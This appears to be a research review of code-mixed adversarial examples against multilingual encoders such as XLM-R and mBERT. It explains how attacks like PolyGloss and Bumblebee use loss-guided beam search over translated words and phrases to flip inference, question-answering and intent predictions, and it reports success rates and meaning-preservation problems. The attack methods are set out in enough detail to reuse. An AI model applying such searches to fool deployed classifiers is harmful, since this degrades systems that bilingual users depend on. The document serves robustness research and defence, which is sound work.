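# Code-mixed adversarial examples and adversarial training for multilingual robustness

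## Code-mixing, adversarial examples and adversarial training

Code-mixing is the use of words or phrases from two or more languages within one sentence. For example, someone who speaks English and French might say "We didn't know where les gens allaient" instead of "We didn't know where the people were traveling to." A program with enough dictionaries can produce "We no sabíamos wohin les gens were traveling", which mixes English, Spanish, German and French. Hardly anyone talks like that, but a reader who knows all four languages gets the same meaning from it.

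Software that handles the English sentence correctly may get the mixed ones wrong. Tan and Joty (2021) generated the English–French version above with a program, described in *Code-Mixing on Sesame Street*, that looks for language switches that change a language model's answer. A code-mixed adversarial example is a sentence like this one, in which some words change language and the meaning stays the same, but the model's answer changes. Adversarial training adds such sentences, with their correct answers, to the model's training data so that the model learns to answer them correctly.

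*A Two-Way Street* (Mazumder and Anil, 2026), a survey of research on code-mixed text and speech, describes ordinary code-mixing as frequent on social media, in messaging and in everyday talk. It cites tests across 18 languages in which large language models were less accurate on code-mixed input.

In most code-mixed sentences, one language supplies the grammar, including the word order. Linguists call this the matrix language, and they call a language that contributes inserted words or phrases an embedded language. In "We didn't know where les gens allaient", English is the matrix language and French is the embedded language. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (Sheth, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reports that inserting foreign words into English text tends to lower a model's performance, while inserting English words into text in another language often raises it. In *Can Large Language Models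 Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026), native speakers rated machine-generated mixtures of English and other languages as more natural when the other language was the matrix language. Tan and Joty used English as the matrix language throughout, partly because software for translating from English was easy to get.

Researchers disagree about whether "code-switching" and "code-mixing" mean different things. Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, use "code-switching" only for changes of language between sentences and "code-mixing" for changes within a clause. Tan and Joty make much the same distinction. Mazumder and Anil treat the two words as synonyms, as do Khanuja, Dandapat and colleagues (2020) in *GLUECoS*, a collection of tests for mixed-language text. The disagreement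 has little effect on robustness research because the attacks and training methods mix languages within sentences, whichever term is used. A paper with "code-switched" in its title may well be about code-mixing in the narrow sense.

### Where speakers switch

Under the equivalence constraint, bilingual speakers tend to switch languages at points where the words on either side of the switch follow the sentence structure rules of both languages. The constraint came from a line of work that includes Poplack (1980), *Sometimes I'll start a sentence in Spanish Y TERMINO EN ESPAÑOL*. That study analysed the speech of twenty Puerto Rican residents of East Harlem, some fluent in both languages and some not.

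One speaker said "I told him that pa' que la trajera ligero", where the Spanish means "so that he would bring it fast". English and Spanish line up phrase by phrase up to "that", so the speaker could switch languages there. The speaker said the rest in Spanish, including "la trajera" ("would bring it"), where Spanish puts the pronoun before the verb and English puts it after.

Poplack contrasts this with a sentence that another linguist, Gingras, had invented as a test: "El man que came ayer wants John comprar a car nuevo". It is about a man who visited the day before and would like John to get a new car. The first half of the sentence satisfies the constraint, but the second half violates it. "Wants" takes an infinitive in English, whereas Spanish requires the subjunctive, and "a car nuevo" puts the adjective after an English noun, following Spanish word order. All 26 of the Mexican American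 bilinguals whom Gingras asked rejected the sentence.

Programs don't have a grammar for every language pair, so engineers replaced the constraint with a test of word order. The method in *Code-Switched Language Models Using Neural Based Synthetic Data from Parallel Sentences* (2019) starts with a sentence and its translation and links each word to its counterpart. If two words are at positions $a_i < a_j$ in one language and their counterparts are at $b_i > b_j$ in the other, the links cross, and the method does not allow a switch there. For example, the English "is actually" corresponds to the Chinese 其实是, literally "actually is", so switching languages between the two words would put one of the languages in the wrong order. Tan and Joty used a version of this rule to make their attack's sentences more natural.

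However, a program can follow the equivalence constraint on word order at every switch and still produce a kind of mixing that is unusual in real speech. Poplack's 2013 retrospective, *The second decade (1973–1983)*, reported that studies of tens of thousands of examples from spontaneous speech had found the vast majority of mixing to consist of single foreign words. Nearly all of these immediately take on the grammar of the surrounding language. Poplack classes them as borrowings, to which the constraint does not apply, and adds that most of the supposed counterexamples to the constraint are single words of this kind. Switches of several words, which the constraint does describe, are relatively rare. These findings are hard to reconcile with an assumption behind Tan and Joty's phrase-level attack, that people borrow phrases more often than single words.

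### Multilingual encoders and the XNLI task

The early experiments on code-mixed adversarial examples used multilingual encoders, which are neural networks that convert a sentence into lists of numbers, from which a small additional layer predicts a label. The two most common are mBERT, trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages, and XLM-R, trained on a much larger body of web pages in about as many languages. The training text was monolingual in the sense that the designers made no attempt to mix languages within a sentence.

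Developers then train the encoder further on labelled examples of a task, usually in English because English examples are plentiful, and test it in other languages. This is called zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, where "zero-shot" means that the model gets no labelled examples in the test language. It works surprisingly well, which raised the question of whether a model that handles French and English separately can also handle text that mixes them.

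The usual test is natural language inference, in the form used in *XNLI* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018). The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair *entailment* if the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* if the premise rules it out, and *neutral* otherwise. For example, "You don't have to stay there" entails "You can leave." The sentence about the travelling people is also a hypothesis from this dataset, and its premise is "We didn't know where they were going." XLM-R correctly labelled the English pair *entailment*, but it switched to *neutral* when the hypothesis contained *les gens allaient*.

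To build XNLI, Conneau and colleagues took 250 sentences from each of ten English sources, had crowdworkers write three hypotheses for each sentence, one per label, and had translators put the resulting 7,500 pairs into fourteen other languages. The translated pairs kept their English labels. Two bilingual annotators relabelled samples and matched the agreed label for 85% of the English pairs and 83% of the French ones. Translation therefore made the labels only slightly less reliable, but a score near 100% would mean little on a task where careful people disagree this often. In Tan and Joty's experiments, after training in English only, the larger version of XLM-R averaged 79.85% over the fifteen languages and mBERT averaged 65.66%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

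XNLI is useful for research on code-mixing because each sentence exists in fifteen languages. A program can take a phrase from a human translation and insert it into the English original. However, nobody wrote any of the dataset's sentences as code-mixed text.

### Adversarial examples and the attacker's access

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines an adversarial example as a modified input that resembles the original but changes the model's prediction to suit the attacker. In image recognition, where much of the early work took place, this means a person can barely see the change. Readers can easily see when a phrase has been switched into French, so a code-mixed example has to resemble the original in meaning.

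That condition is harder to check than a difference in pixels. Conneau and colleagues found one pair in which the English word "upright" followed from "standing", but the Chinese translator had written "sitting upright", which contradicts "standing". If a program copies the Chinese phrase into the English sentence, a model that answers "contradiction" is correct, but the attack still counts as a success. Some of any attack's reported successes may come from translation errors like this one.

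Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and may only be able to send inputs and observe the outputs. NIST calls anything in between a grey-box attack, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. Black-box attackers can sometimes see the model's confidence in each answer as well as the final label. Tan and Joty's 2021 black-box attacks require this kind of additional output because they use a score for how badly the model does on each candidate sentence.

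### The training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard mathematical form. They wrote it for images, with a small change added to the pixel values. For sentences it becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an input, such as a premise and hypothesis, and $y$ is its correct label. The pair comes from $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution of examples on which the model should do well, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution. The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are $\theta$. The loss $L$ is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability and high otherwise. $S(x)$ is the set of altered versions of $x$ that the attacker may use, and $x'$ is one of them.

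The inner maximum in the formula is the attacker's task, which is to find the permitted version of each example on which the model does worst. In the outer minimum, the parameters are chosen to keep the loss low even on those versions. In practice, a developer alternates between the two steps because each change to the parameters can create new weak points.

The hard part of adversarial training is finding the input that maximises the loss. A sentence with ten phrases, each of which can stay in English or appear in any of fourteen other languages, has $15^{10}$ versions, about 577 billion. For images, Mądry and colleagues increased the loss in many small steps, restarted from many random points, and kept reaching similar values, which they took as good evidence that their search was reliable. Their trained networks still classified more than 89% of handwritten digits correctly under the strongest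 attacks they tried, but only 46% of small colour photographs. Text does not allow such small steps, because no word lies halfway between "people" and *gens*. An attack on text has to try substitutions and may miss the worst one, so a model's true worst-case accuracy can be lower than its measured accuracy.

A developer can also skip the search and train on randomly chosen members of $S(x)$, as Tan and Joty do. This takes much less compute, but it replaces the maximum in the formula with an average, and a model can have a low average loss and still fail on a few versions of each sentence.

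The choice of $S(x)$ limits which attacks the training can protect against. If the loss is low for every member of the set, no attack within the set can succeed, but the formula gives no guarantee for sentences outside it. In code-mixing, $S(x)$ is the perturbation family, defined by the permitted languages, the size of the pieces to swap, and the script. Many Hindi speakers type the language in Latin letters, a practice called transliteration. If a recipe inserts Hindi words only in Devanagari, the script of printed Hindi, these speakers' transliterated messages fall outside the set even when every word in them has a counterpart inside it.

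### Natural, random and worst-case mixing

A test of robustness to code-mixing can use any of three kinds of text, and a good score on one does not guarantee a good score on another.

Natural code-mixed text, which people wrote or said for their own purposes, is the most relevant kind and the scarcest. The Hindi–English inference test in Khanuja and colleagues' collection has 130 pairs, while XNLI has 5,010 test pairs per language. With only 130 pairs, chance alone can move a score by several points, enough to hide a modest benefit from training.

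A program can create mixed text by switching words at random, or it can create worst-case mixed text by searching for the switches that most harm a particular model's performance. Random mixing serves as the baseline for the search because it shows how much harm the mere presence of foreign words does. On XNLI, random mixing lowered the larger XLM-R's accuracy by about five points, while Tan and Joty's search lowered it by more than seventy.

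It is less clear how much random mixing differs from natural mixing. Winata and colleagues had language models rewrite difficult factual questions in two ways, with random switches and with instructions to mix naturally, then tested eleven models, including GPT-4.1, on both sets. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average score was 16.89 for the plain English questions, 14.51 for the random mixtures and 14.58 for the natural-sounding ones. A more natural style therefore made almost no difference for these models. But language models wrote both sets, and neither has the misspellings, slang and improvised transliteration of a real group chat.

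The central question is whether training on random or worst-case mixtures makes a model more accurate on natural ones. Tan and Joty thought it reasonable to expect that a system robust to their adversaries would also do better on real mixed text in the same languages. That depends on what the model learns from the altered sentences. If it learns that *les gens* and "the people" mean the same thing wherever they occur, the benefit should carry over to sentences that people write. If it only adapts to one program's way of swapping phrases, its accuracy on that program's examples can rise considerably with little gain for bilingual users.

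## How an attack chooses which words to switch

An attacker who uses code-mixed text has to find words in other languages that mean the same as the English ones, and then find a combination of them that the model gets wrong. Tan and Joty wrote two programs that search for the combination in the same way but get their translations from different sources. PolyGloss replaces single words with translations from bilingual dictionaries, while Bumblebee replaces phrases with ones copied from translations of the whole sentence.

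Both programs carry out the attacker's half of the training objective in the previous section. They look for the altered sentence

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)$$

where $S(x)$ is now the set of sentences that the program can build from the original, and $x^{*}$ is the one with the highest loss. On a task like XNLI, the loss is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If the model gives *entailment* a probability of 0.95, the loss is 0.05. If the probability drops to 0.30, the loss rises to 1.20 and the answer is wrong, because one of the other two labels must have a probability of at least 0.35.

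The programs use beam search to find a sentence with a high loss. They go through the original sentence from the start. At each word or phrase, they try every available switch, compute the loss for each resulting sentence, and keep the versions with the highest loss. The number of versions kept is the beam width. Tan and Joty used a width of 1 in their main experiments, so the search kept only one version at each step. For a sentence with ten phrases and fourteen embedded languages, a search at this width tests at most 140 altered sentences instead of 577 billion.

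A search this narrow can miss a switch that has no effect alone but does a lot of harm when combined with a later one. In practice, widening the beam helped very little, while adding more embedded languages helped much more. With Swahili as the only embedded language, Bumblebee's success rate against the smaller version of XLM-R was 48.52% at width 1 and 49.67% at width 3. Keeping the width at 1 and adding French raised the rate to 69.09%, and adding Spanish as well raised it to 75.73%.

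### PolyGloss

PolyGloss first looks up each English word in a dictionary for each embedded language. Many words have several meanings, and picking the wrong translation changes the meaning of the sentence. For example, a French dictionary gives *banque* for a bank that holds money and *rive* for the bank of a river.

Tan and Joty solve this by translating the whole sentence and keeping only the dictionary entries that occur in the translation. If the French translation contains *rive*, the program can use *rive* but not *banque*. This works for any language with a translation system and needs no hand-built list of word senses. XNLI includes human translations, so the program could check against those for the languages XNLI covers.

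The filter also discards many good substitutes. A translator may choose a synonym that the dictionary lacks, or use a different form of the word, and then PolyGloss has no candidate for that word in that language. Tan and Joty estimate that the filter leaves about one candidate per word and language.

The resulting sentences can change language at every word. One example from the paper's appendix begins "He vardı yedi hermanas and no brothers", where *vardı* and *yedi* are Turkish and *hermanas* is Spanish for "sisters". Someone who knows the three languages can easily recover the meaning. However, a dictionary can supply a word with the right meaning but the wrong grammar for its new position. *Vardı* means "there was" or "there were", which is how Turkish expresses having something, so it doesn't fit after "He".

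### Bumblebee

Bumblebee does without the dictionary. It takes the English sentence and its translations, works out which words correspond, and copies whole phrases across.

The first step is word alignment. Bumblebee uses a tool that Jalili Sabet, Dufter and colleagues (2020), in *SimAlign*, built on multilingual encoders. From the encoder's numbers for each word, the tool computes a similarity $S_{ij}$ between English word $i$ and foreign word $j$. Under the matching rule that Tan and Joty chose, the tool then pairs the words so that

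$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} A_{ij} S_{ij}$$

is as large as possible, where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if the two words are a pair and 0 otherwise. Each word can have at most one partner.

In the second step, the program extracts phrases. Under the usual rule in phrase-based translation, a block of English words matches a block of foreign words if no word in either block is aligned to a word outside the other. Each matching foreign block becomes a candidate to replace its English block.

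The third step is the beam search, in which Bumblebee also rejects a switch if the new phrase is in the same language as the word before it and would put that language's words in the wrong order. This restriction is Tan and Joty's version of the equivalence constraint, and it is weaker than the linguists' version because it does not apply where two different languages meet. It still makes the attack somewhat less effective. On a thirteen-language version of XNLI, the larger XLM-R kept 11.31% accuracy under Bumblebee with the restriction and 5.22% without it.

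In the example about the travelling people, XLM-R correctly labels the original hypothesis, "We didn't know where the people were traveling to", as *entailment*, and Bumblebee records the loss. The French translation of the hypothesis contains *les gens allaient*. *Les gens* corresponds to "the people", and the verb *allaient* covers "were traveling to", so the three French words and the five English ones can form a matching pair of phrases. Bumblebee puts the French phrase into the English hypothesis and runs the model again. This single switch lowers the probability of *entailment* enough that the model predicts *neutral*. In the version that Tan and Joty printed, the premise and the first four words of the hypothesis are still in English.

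Other examples use several languages at once. In one, the premise is that two or three aircraft arrive in a week, and the hypothesis is that no aircraft ever arrive. Bumblebee replaced the opening of the premise with a Russian phrase followed by the Swahili word *mahali* ("place"), and changed the hypothesis to "从来没有 aircraft arriving", where the Chinese means "there have never been". XLM-R's prediction changed from *contradiction*, which was correct, to *entailment*. The Russian phrase is ungrammatical because its first word, the preposition *в*, is missing, but the two sentences still contradict each other.

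Bumblebee does not need professional translations. For English and French, Tan and Joty also tried a translation system trained without any translated sentence pairs, and the attack worked slightly better, leaving the smaller XLM-R with 46.78% accuracy instead of 49.00%. The attack is also fairly fast, taking 60 to 90 minutes for all 5,010 test pairs in fifteen languages on eight graphics processors of a kind common at the time.

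### How much of the damage comes from the search

Tan and Joty attacked four multilingual encoders that had learned the task from English examples only. The fourth, Unicoder, has about as many parameters as XLM-R base, the smaller version of XLM-R. They also measured each model's accuracy on random mixtures, for which the program picks from the same kind of candidates without using the loss. The table below gives the results on XNLI in per cent, with the differences in the last two columns.

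| Model | Unaltered text | Random mixing | Bumblebee | Points lost to mixing | Further points lost to the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | 79.85 | 75.04 | 8.18 | 4.81 | 66.86 |
| XLM-R base | 74.06 | 65.19 | 3.53 | 8.87 | 61.66 |
| Unicoder | 73.69 | 65.55 | 3.61 | 8.14 | 61.94 |
| mBERT | 65.66 | 59.17 | 4.45 | 6.49 | 54.72 |

Random mixing lowers XLM-R base's accuracy by 8.87 points, from 74.06 to 65.19, and the search lowers it by another 61.66 points, to 3.53. About seven eighths of the total drop therefore comes from tailoring the switches to the model. The larger XLM-R does better than the base version on random mixtures, but its accuracy after the search is almost as low.

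Mixing probably lowers scores by more than the table shows. The first column is an average over fifteen languages, including Swahili and Urdu, in which the models are weak, but the mixed sentences all start from English, in which the models are strongest. *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning* (Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi, 2024) tested an XLM-R model whose average over the same fifteen languages works out to 80.5%, close to that of Tan and Joty's large model. It scored 89.3% in English. Measured from that English score, random mixing lowers the large model's score by about 14 points instead of 5. This doesn't affect the comparison between random mixing and Bumblebee, because both start from the English sentences.

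The random figure in that comparison is the accuracy on one mixture per sentence, averaged over five runs, whereas Bumblebee tries many mixtures of each sentence and needs only one to succeed. If a model's errors on different mixtures of a sentence were independent, a model that gets 65.19% of random mixtures right would get eight in a row right only $0.6519^8 \approx 3.3\%$ of the time, which is about XLM-R base's accuracy under Bumblebee. Real errors are not independent, since some sentences are easy in any mixture, so eight random attempts would lower accuracy less than that. But some of the 61.66-point gap must come from the number of attempts rather than from how Bumblebee chooses them. A baseline that keeps the worst of, say, a hundred random mixtures would separate the two effects.

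The figure of 3.53% is the share of sentences for which the search found no harmful mixture. The random column is much closer to what happens when a bilingual person types one mixed sentence. Tan and Joty give Bumblebee an 89.75% success rate against the large model. This is the share of the model's original accuracy that the attack removed, as accuracy fell from 79.85 to 8.18.

### More languages and another task

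Much of the damage comes from the number of embedded languages. Tan and Joty ran PolyGloss on two variants of XNLI. XNLI-13 leaves out Swahili and Urdu, for which they had no suitable dictionaries, and XNLI-31 adds machine translations into eighteen more languages. On XNLI-13, XLM-R large's accuracy fell from 81.10% to 28.28% when PolyGloss filtered its candidates, and to 6.06% when it did not.

The unfiltered attack may have done better because it used words with the wrong meaning. To test this, Tan and Joty kept the filter and gave the attack more languages to draw on. On XNLI-31, the filtered attack cut the same model's accuracy from 80.60% to 8.76%. A shortage of candidate words can therefore account for most of the gap between 28.28% and 6.06%. Some of the unfiltered words may still have had the wrong meaning, but an attacker with enough languages can do nearly as much damage without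 such words.

Most people who mix languages use two, so attacks that embed a single language are closer to ordinary use. They also reduce accuracy much less than attacks that embed several. Under Bumblebee, XLM-R base kept 56.26% accuracy on English mixed with Romanian, 55.42% with German, 49.00% with French, 48.62% with Hindi, 38.54% with Swahili and 36.32% with Vietnamese. Accuracy tends to be higher for languages that make up more of the model's training text. Afrikaans is one exception. It had the least training text in this comparison but slightly higher accuracy than French, perhaps because the model was trained on so much text in related languages. With four embedded languages, accuracy was 27.74% for Danish, German, Dutch and Swedish, and 12.53% for Indonesian, Thai, Filipino and Vietnamese.

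The attack also works on question answering. XQuAD has 1,190 questions in eleven languages, each with a passage in which the model has to mark the answer. Tan and Joty altered only the question. They scored the answers by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, and by exact match. The large XLM-R fell from 75.64 to 35.32 on F1 and from 61.39% to 22.52% on exact match. The base version's F1 fell from 68.90 to 17.95. These falls are smaller than on XNLI, where a model has only three labels and the attack can alter both sentences. Tan and Joty attribute much of the damage on both tasks to the models' reliance on words that the two texts share.

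All of these models date from 2020 or earlier. Tests of newer models have mostly measured mixing without a search, so their results should be compared with the random column. *Lost in the Mix* (Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced about a fifth of the words in English test items at random, using one embedded language at a time, and averaged the results over XNLI, a reading test and a general-knowledge test. Llama 70B, a large open model, fell from 70% to between 67% and 68%. The 8-billion-parameter version fell further, from 59% to between 50% and 54%. Switching only nouns and following the linguists' constraints hurt the models about as much as random replacement did, and hurt the 70-billion-parameter model slightly more.

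On Winata and colleagues' factual questions, random mixing lowered GPT-4.1's F1 score from 40.10 to 36.79. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (2026) mixes other languages into Romanian text. One of its mixing methods, random replacement, produced visibly worse text, yet GPT-5 mini's results varied by at most 5% between methods. Newer models thus lose a few points to random mixing, as the large XLM-R did in 2021. These results are little evidence of how newer models would handle an attack that searches for the most damaging words to switch, since the large XLM-R also looked fairly robust until Tan and Joty ran such a search.

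### An attack on a flight-booking assistant

In *Call Larisa Ivanovna*, Birshert and Artemova (2021) applied a similar method to software that interprets requests to a digital assistant. For "what are the flights from las vegas to ontario", the software has to recognise the intent (to find a flight) and fill the slots (the departure city and the destination). The requests come from MultiATIS++, a collection of questions about air travel in English, German, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese, with 893 test sentences per language.

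The attack inserts words from only one other language at a time, on the grounds that most people who mix languages are bilingual. It goes through the English words of a request in random order, replaces each with a translation, and keeps the translation unless it lowers the model's loss. When a translation has more words than the original, the attack extends the slot label to cover all of them.

Birshert and Artemova call this a grey-box attack, although it needs about the same access to the model as Tan and Joty's black-box programs. Its two versions get their translations from different sources. The word-level version translates each word by itself with a machine translation model. The phrase-level version aligns the request with its human translation and takes whatever the aligner has linked to the word. Despite its name, it still replaces one English word at a time.

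The models in the main comparison, versions of mBERT and XLM-R, had trained on requests in all seven languages. Before the attack, they got the intent and every slot right in 83% of requests. The word-level attack reduced this to 14% and the phrase-level attack to 35%. Most of the errors were in the slots. Under the word-level attack, intent accuracy fell from 98% to 88%, while the F1 score for slots fell from 0.95 to 0.60.

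Models trained only on English requests started lower, at 60%, and fell to 5% and 10%. Training in each language separately therefore helped, but the models' scores still dropped sharply on sentences that mixed two languages from their training.

It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the search because Birshert and Artemova gave no figure for random switching. Their attack has at most one foreign candidate for each word, fewer than Bumblebee, so the number of choices matters less. In both papers, the attack that translates words without context does the most damage. This is the word-level attack in Birshert and Artemova's paper and unfiltered PolyGloss in Tan and Joty's. A shortage of candidates was a good explanation for the gap between versions in Tan and Joty's experiments. It is a weaker explanation for Birshert and Artemova's results, although the aligner may leave some words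 without a partner. Wrong translations are therefore more likely to be part of the reason.

### Whether the altered sentences keep their meaning

If a switch changes the meaning of a sentence, as with the Chinese "sitting upright", the model may be right to change its answer. The blog post accompanying Tan and Joty's paper lists guaranteed preservation of meaning as an advantage of filtered PolyGloss, but the paper says only that human translations make it possible to "mostly guarantee" this, and only at the level of words. For Bumblebee, the paper says that no guarantee is possible, because the aligner is statistical and makes mistakes. Tan and Joty found that it often paired the English article "the" with the Chinese particle 的, which marks possession, among other uses. The matching rule may encourage such errors because it keeps adding pairs until no more are possible, so a word like "the",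 which has no counterpart in Chinese, can be paired with whatever word is left over.

The paper's appendix has examples of more serious problems. It compares sentences that bilingual volunteers mixed by hand with Bumblebee's versions. One hypothesis is about a lending fund that doesn't get all the interest on a loan in some cases, but Bumblebee's Vietnamese version uses *sự quan tâm*, which means interest in the sense of attention or concern. According to the blog post, Bumblebee uses the correct sense because it copies from a translation, but that is only true if the translator chose the correct sense.

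Vietnamese poses a further difficulty because it puts spaces between syllables, and many words have two. In another of Bumblebee's sentences, "everything" has become *tất*, which is only the first half of *tất cả*. A third contains *hy suất*, a non-word that seems to join the first half of *hy sinh* ("sacrifice") to the second half of *lãi suất* ("interest rate"). For the question-answering test, Tan and Joty divided Vietnamese text at its spaces, and judging by these sentences, the aligner seems to have received text in the same form. This may partly explain why Vietnamese did the most damage of any single language, even though XLM-R had seen more text in Vietnamese than in almost any other language in the comparison. Tan and Joty suggest other reasons, including the small overlap in vocabulary between Vietnamese and English.

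The French examples in the same appendix are also odd, probably because their two labels were swapped. The sentences labelled as the volunteers' include "Tout ce que je true" ("Everything that I true"), which is missing a verb, while those labelled as Bumblebee's are fluent and leave out some accents, as people do when they type quickly.

Birshert and Artemova's paper has a similar error in its example of the phrase-level attack. The attack changes the start of the request from "please find flights" to "encontre find flights". *Encontre* is Portuguese for "find", so the aligner has linked it to the wrong word. The request is still clear and its label is still right, but it has lost the word "please" and now has the same verb in two languages.

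Neither paper reports having people relabel the attacked sentences. Tan and Joty show side-by-side examples in their appendix but did not ask anyone for the correct labels, and Birshert and Artemova leave checking the plausibility of their sentences to future work. The share of successful attacks that are real model errors is therefore unknown, and the best available evidence comes from related tests.

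The translations that Bumblebee copies from may not preserve the original XNLI labels. Conneau and colleagues had found that annotators recovered those labels almost as often from French as from English. Agrawal and colleagues repeated the test with native speakers of English, Hindi and Urdu, who each labelled 200 pairs. The new labels matched the originals for 90.5% of the pairs in English, 66.5% in Hindi and 60% in Urdu. Machine translations did better than the human ones, with 80% for Hindi and 71% for Urdu. In one pair, the English premise describes "a pretty scary day" and the hypothesis says that it was relaxing. The Urdu translator had rendered "pretty" as *khoobsoorat*, which means "beautiful", so the contradiction disappeared. If an attack copies that phrase into the English premise, a model that stops answering *contradiction* is correct.

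Some of the disagreement in such tests has nothing to do with translation, so the English figure is needed as a baseline. In *Myanmar XNLI* (2025), annotators matched the original labels for 63.25% of Burmese pairs and 71.25% of English ones. The Burmese figure is about as low as the Hindi one, but translation might explain only 8 points of the disagreement, compared with 24 for Hindi and 30.5 for Urdu.

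A search makes these errors more common than they are in the translations as a whole, because it keeps the switches that raise the loss, and a mistranslation that changes the correct answer is very likely to raise it. *Double Perturbation* (2021) gives an idea of the size of this effect from attacks that replace English words with synonyms. Annotators judged the sentiment of sentences before and after a replacement. Their judgement stayed the same for 85% of ordinary sentences, but only 71% of sentences that a search had constructed so that the replacement would fool a model.

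A synonym attack's success rate can also depend heavily on how strictly the attack must preserve meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether two well-known attacks had preserved the meaning of the text. The average ratings were 3.28 and 2.70, both below 4, which meant "agree". In one film review, the attack had replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "ride" with "motorbike". When Morris and colleagues tightened one attack's rules until people agreed that the meaning survived, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that four common ways of choosing substitutes produce a large share of invalid words, in some cases because they ignore which sense of a word the sentence uses, as unfiltered PolyGloss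 does.

A stricter standard for preserving meaning would probably reduce the success of code-mixed attacks less than that of synonym attacks. A synonym attack often picks words because they occur in similar contexts, so it can replace "riveting" with "baffling". Bumblebee and filtered PolyGloss take words from a translation of the sentence they are altering, and most of those words will have the right meaning.

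The results for single languages support this. French is the fairest test because its translations preserve the labels and its words are easy to align with English ones. In Jalili Sabet and colleagues' tests, which used a simpler matching rule than Bumblebee's, the aligner based on XLM-R scored an F1 of 0.93 for English and French but only about 0.6 for English and Hindi. Using French phrases alone, Bumblebee cut XLM-R base's accuracy to 49.00%, from an average of 81.32% on unmixed English and French text. Bad translations are too rare in French to explain much of that 32-point fall. Accuracy with Hindi phrases was almost the same, at 48.62%, even though Hindi has far worse translations and alignments. It should have been much lower than with French phrases if errors in the altered sentences caused most of the damage.

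The figures for fourteen embedded languages are less reliable, because the search needs only one translation mistake among the fourteen versions of each sentence. The large XLM-R's true accuracy on valid mixtures from this search is therefore probably above 8.18%, but nobody can work out by how much without relabelling the sentences.

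## Why a switched word can change the prediction

Researchers have two main explanations for why code-mixed text misleads multilingual encoders. One is that classifiers predict inference labels partly from the words that the two sentences share, and switching languages removes shared words. The other is that an encoder represents sentences from different languages differently even when they mean the same thing, so the classifier handles a mixture poorly. Both probably contribute, and their effects are hard to separate. Much of the evidence on later, larger language models fits the simpler explanation that they do better when more of the text is in English.

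### Shared words

A hypothesis that follows from its premise often shares words with it, so a classifier can get many pairs right by looking for matching words. Tan and Joty argue that their models did this, because changing a few words was enough to turn a prediction of *contradiction* into *entailment*. That should not happen so easily if a model compares meanings.

The published examples are weak evidence for this. In one, the premise is "The girl that can help me is all the way across town" and the hypothesis is "There is no one who can help me." Bumblebee replaced "There is no" with the Arabic يوجد, which means "there is". To mean "there is no", the Arabic would also need the word لا, which is missing from the printed example. The altered hypothesis therefore means that someone can help, and the model's new answer, *entailment*, is correct.

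The example about aircraft is better, since the altered hypothesis keeps its meaning. The only English words left in the hypothesis are "aircraft arriving", and the premise contains "aircraft arrive". A classifier that matches words would find two near matches and no "never", so we would expect it to predict *entailment*. But word matching hardly explains the example with *les gens allaient*, where the switch removed only one shared word, "were".

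K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, ran a cleaner test. They trained versions of BERT, the design behind mBERT, on Wikipedia text in two languages at a time. One of the two was "Fake-English", which is English with every character replaced by a different one, so it shares no characters with the other language. They then trained each model on inference examples in Fake-English and tested it on XNLI pairs, some with the premise in one language and the hypothesis in the other. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

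| Other language | Both sentences in Fake-English | Both in the other language | Only the premise in Fake-English | Only the hypothesis in Fake-English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 78.5 | 70.9 | 57.9 | 61.1 |
| Russian | 79.0 | 65.7 | 51.1 | 57.9 |
| Hindi | 79.3 | 59.6 | 45.7 | 55.6 |

The model scores about 60% on pairs with one Spanish sentence, well below its score on pairs entirely in Spanish. If its weaker Spanish were the only problem, the mixed pairs would score between 70.9% and 78.5%, so comparing sentences across languages also lowers the score.

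Tan and Joty found the same effect in XLM-R base. Its accuracy fell from 74.06% to 66.09% when the premise and hypothesis were in different, randomly chosen languages. The accuracy of a model trained on whole-sentence translations fell less, from 77.25% to 72.01%, and code-mixed training reduced the drop further. Each sentence in this test is in one language, so some of the accuracy lost to code-mixing on XNLI may have little to do with mixing languages within a sentence.

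K and colleagues suggest word matching as a possible explanation, but it can't be the only one. If it were, the models would score the same whichever sentence was in Fake-English, since no words match in either case. But they scored higher when the hypothesis was in Fake-English, by 3.2 points for Spanish, 6.8 for Russian and 9.9 for Hindi. The models may also have relied on clues in the hypothesis alone, such as negative words, which they would recognise best in the language of their training examples. If so, failing to recognise "never" would affect the prediction more than losing a word match.

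The words that a premise shares with its hypothesis are easy to confuse with the words that two languages share. K and colleagues' main finding was that shared vocabulary between languages hardly matters for cross-lingual transfer, although Tan and Joty cite their study to suggest that transfer may depend on lexical overlap. Training on real English instead of Fake-English raised accuracy by only 1.4 points in Spanish, 0.7 in Russian and 0.5 in Hindi. Word order mattered more. When K and colleagues thoroughly shuffled the words in the Wikipedia text, accuracy fell from 70.9% to 62.5% in Spanish and from 59.6% to 43.1% in Hindi.

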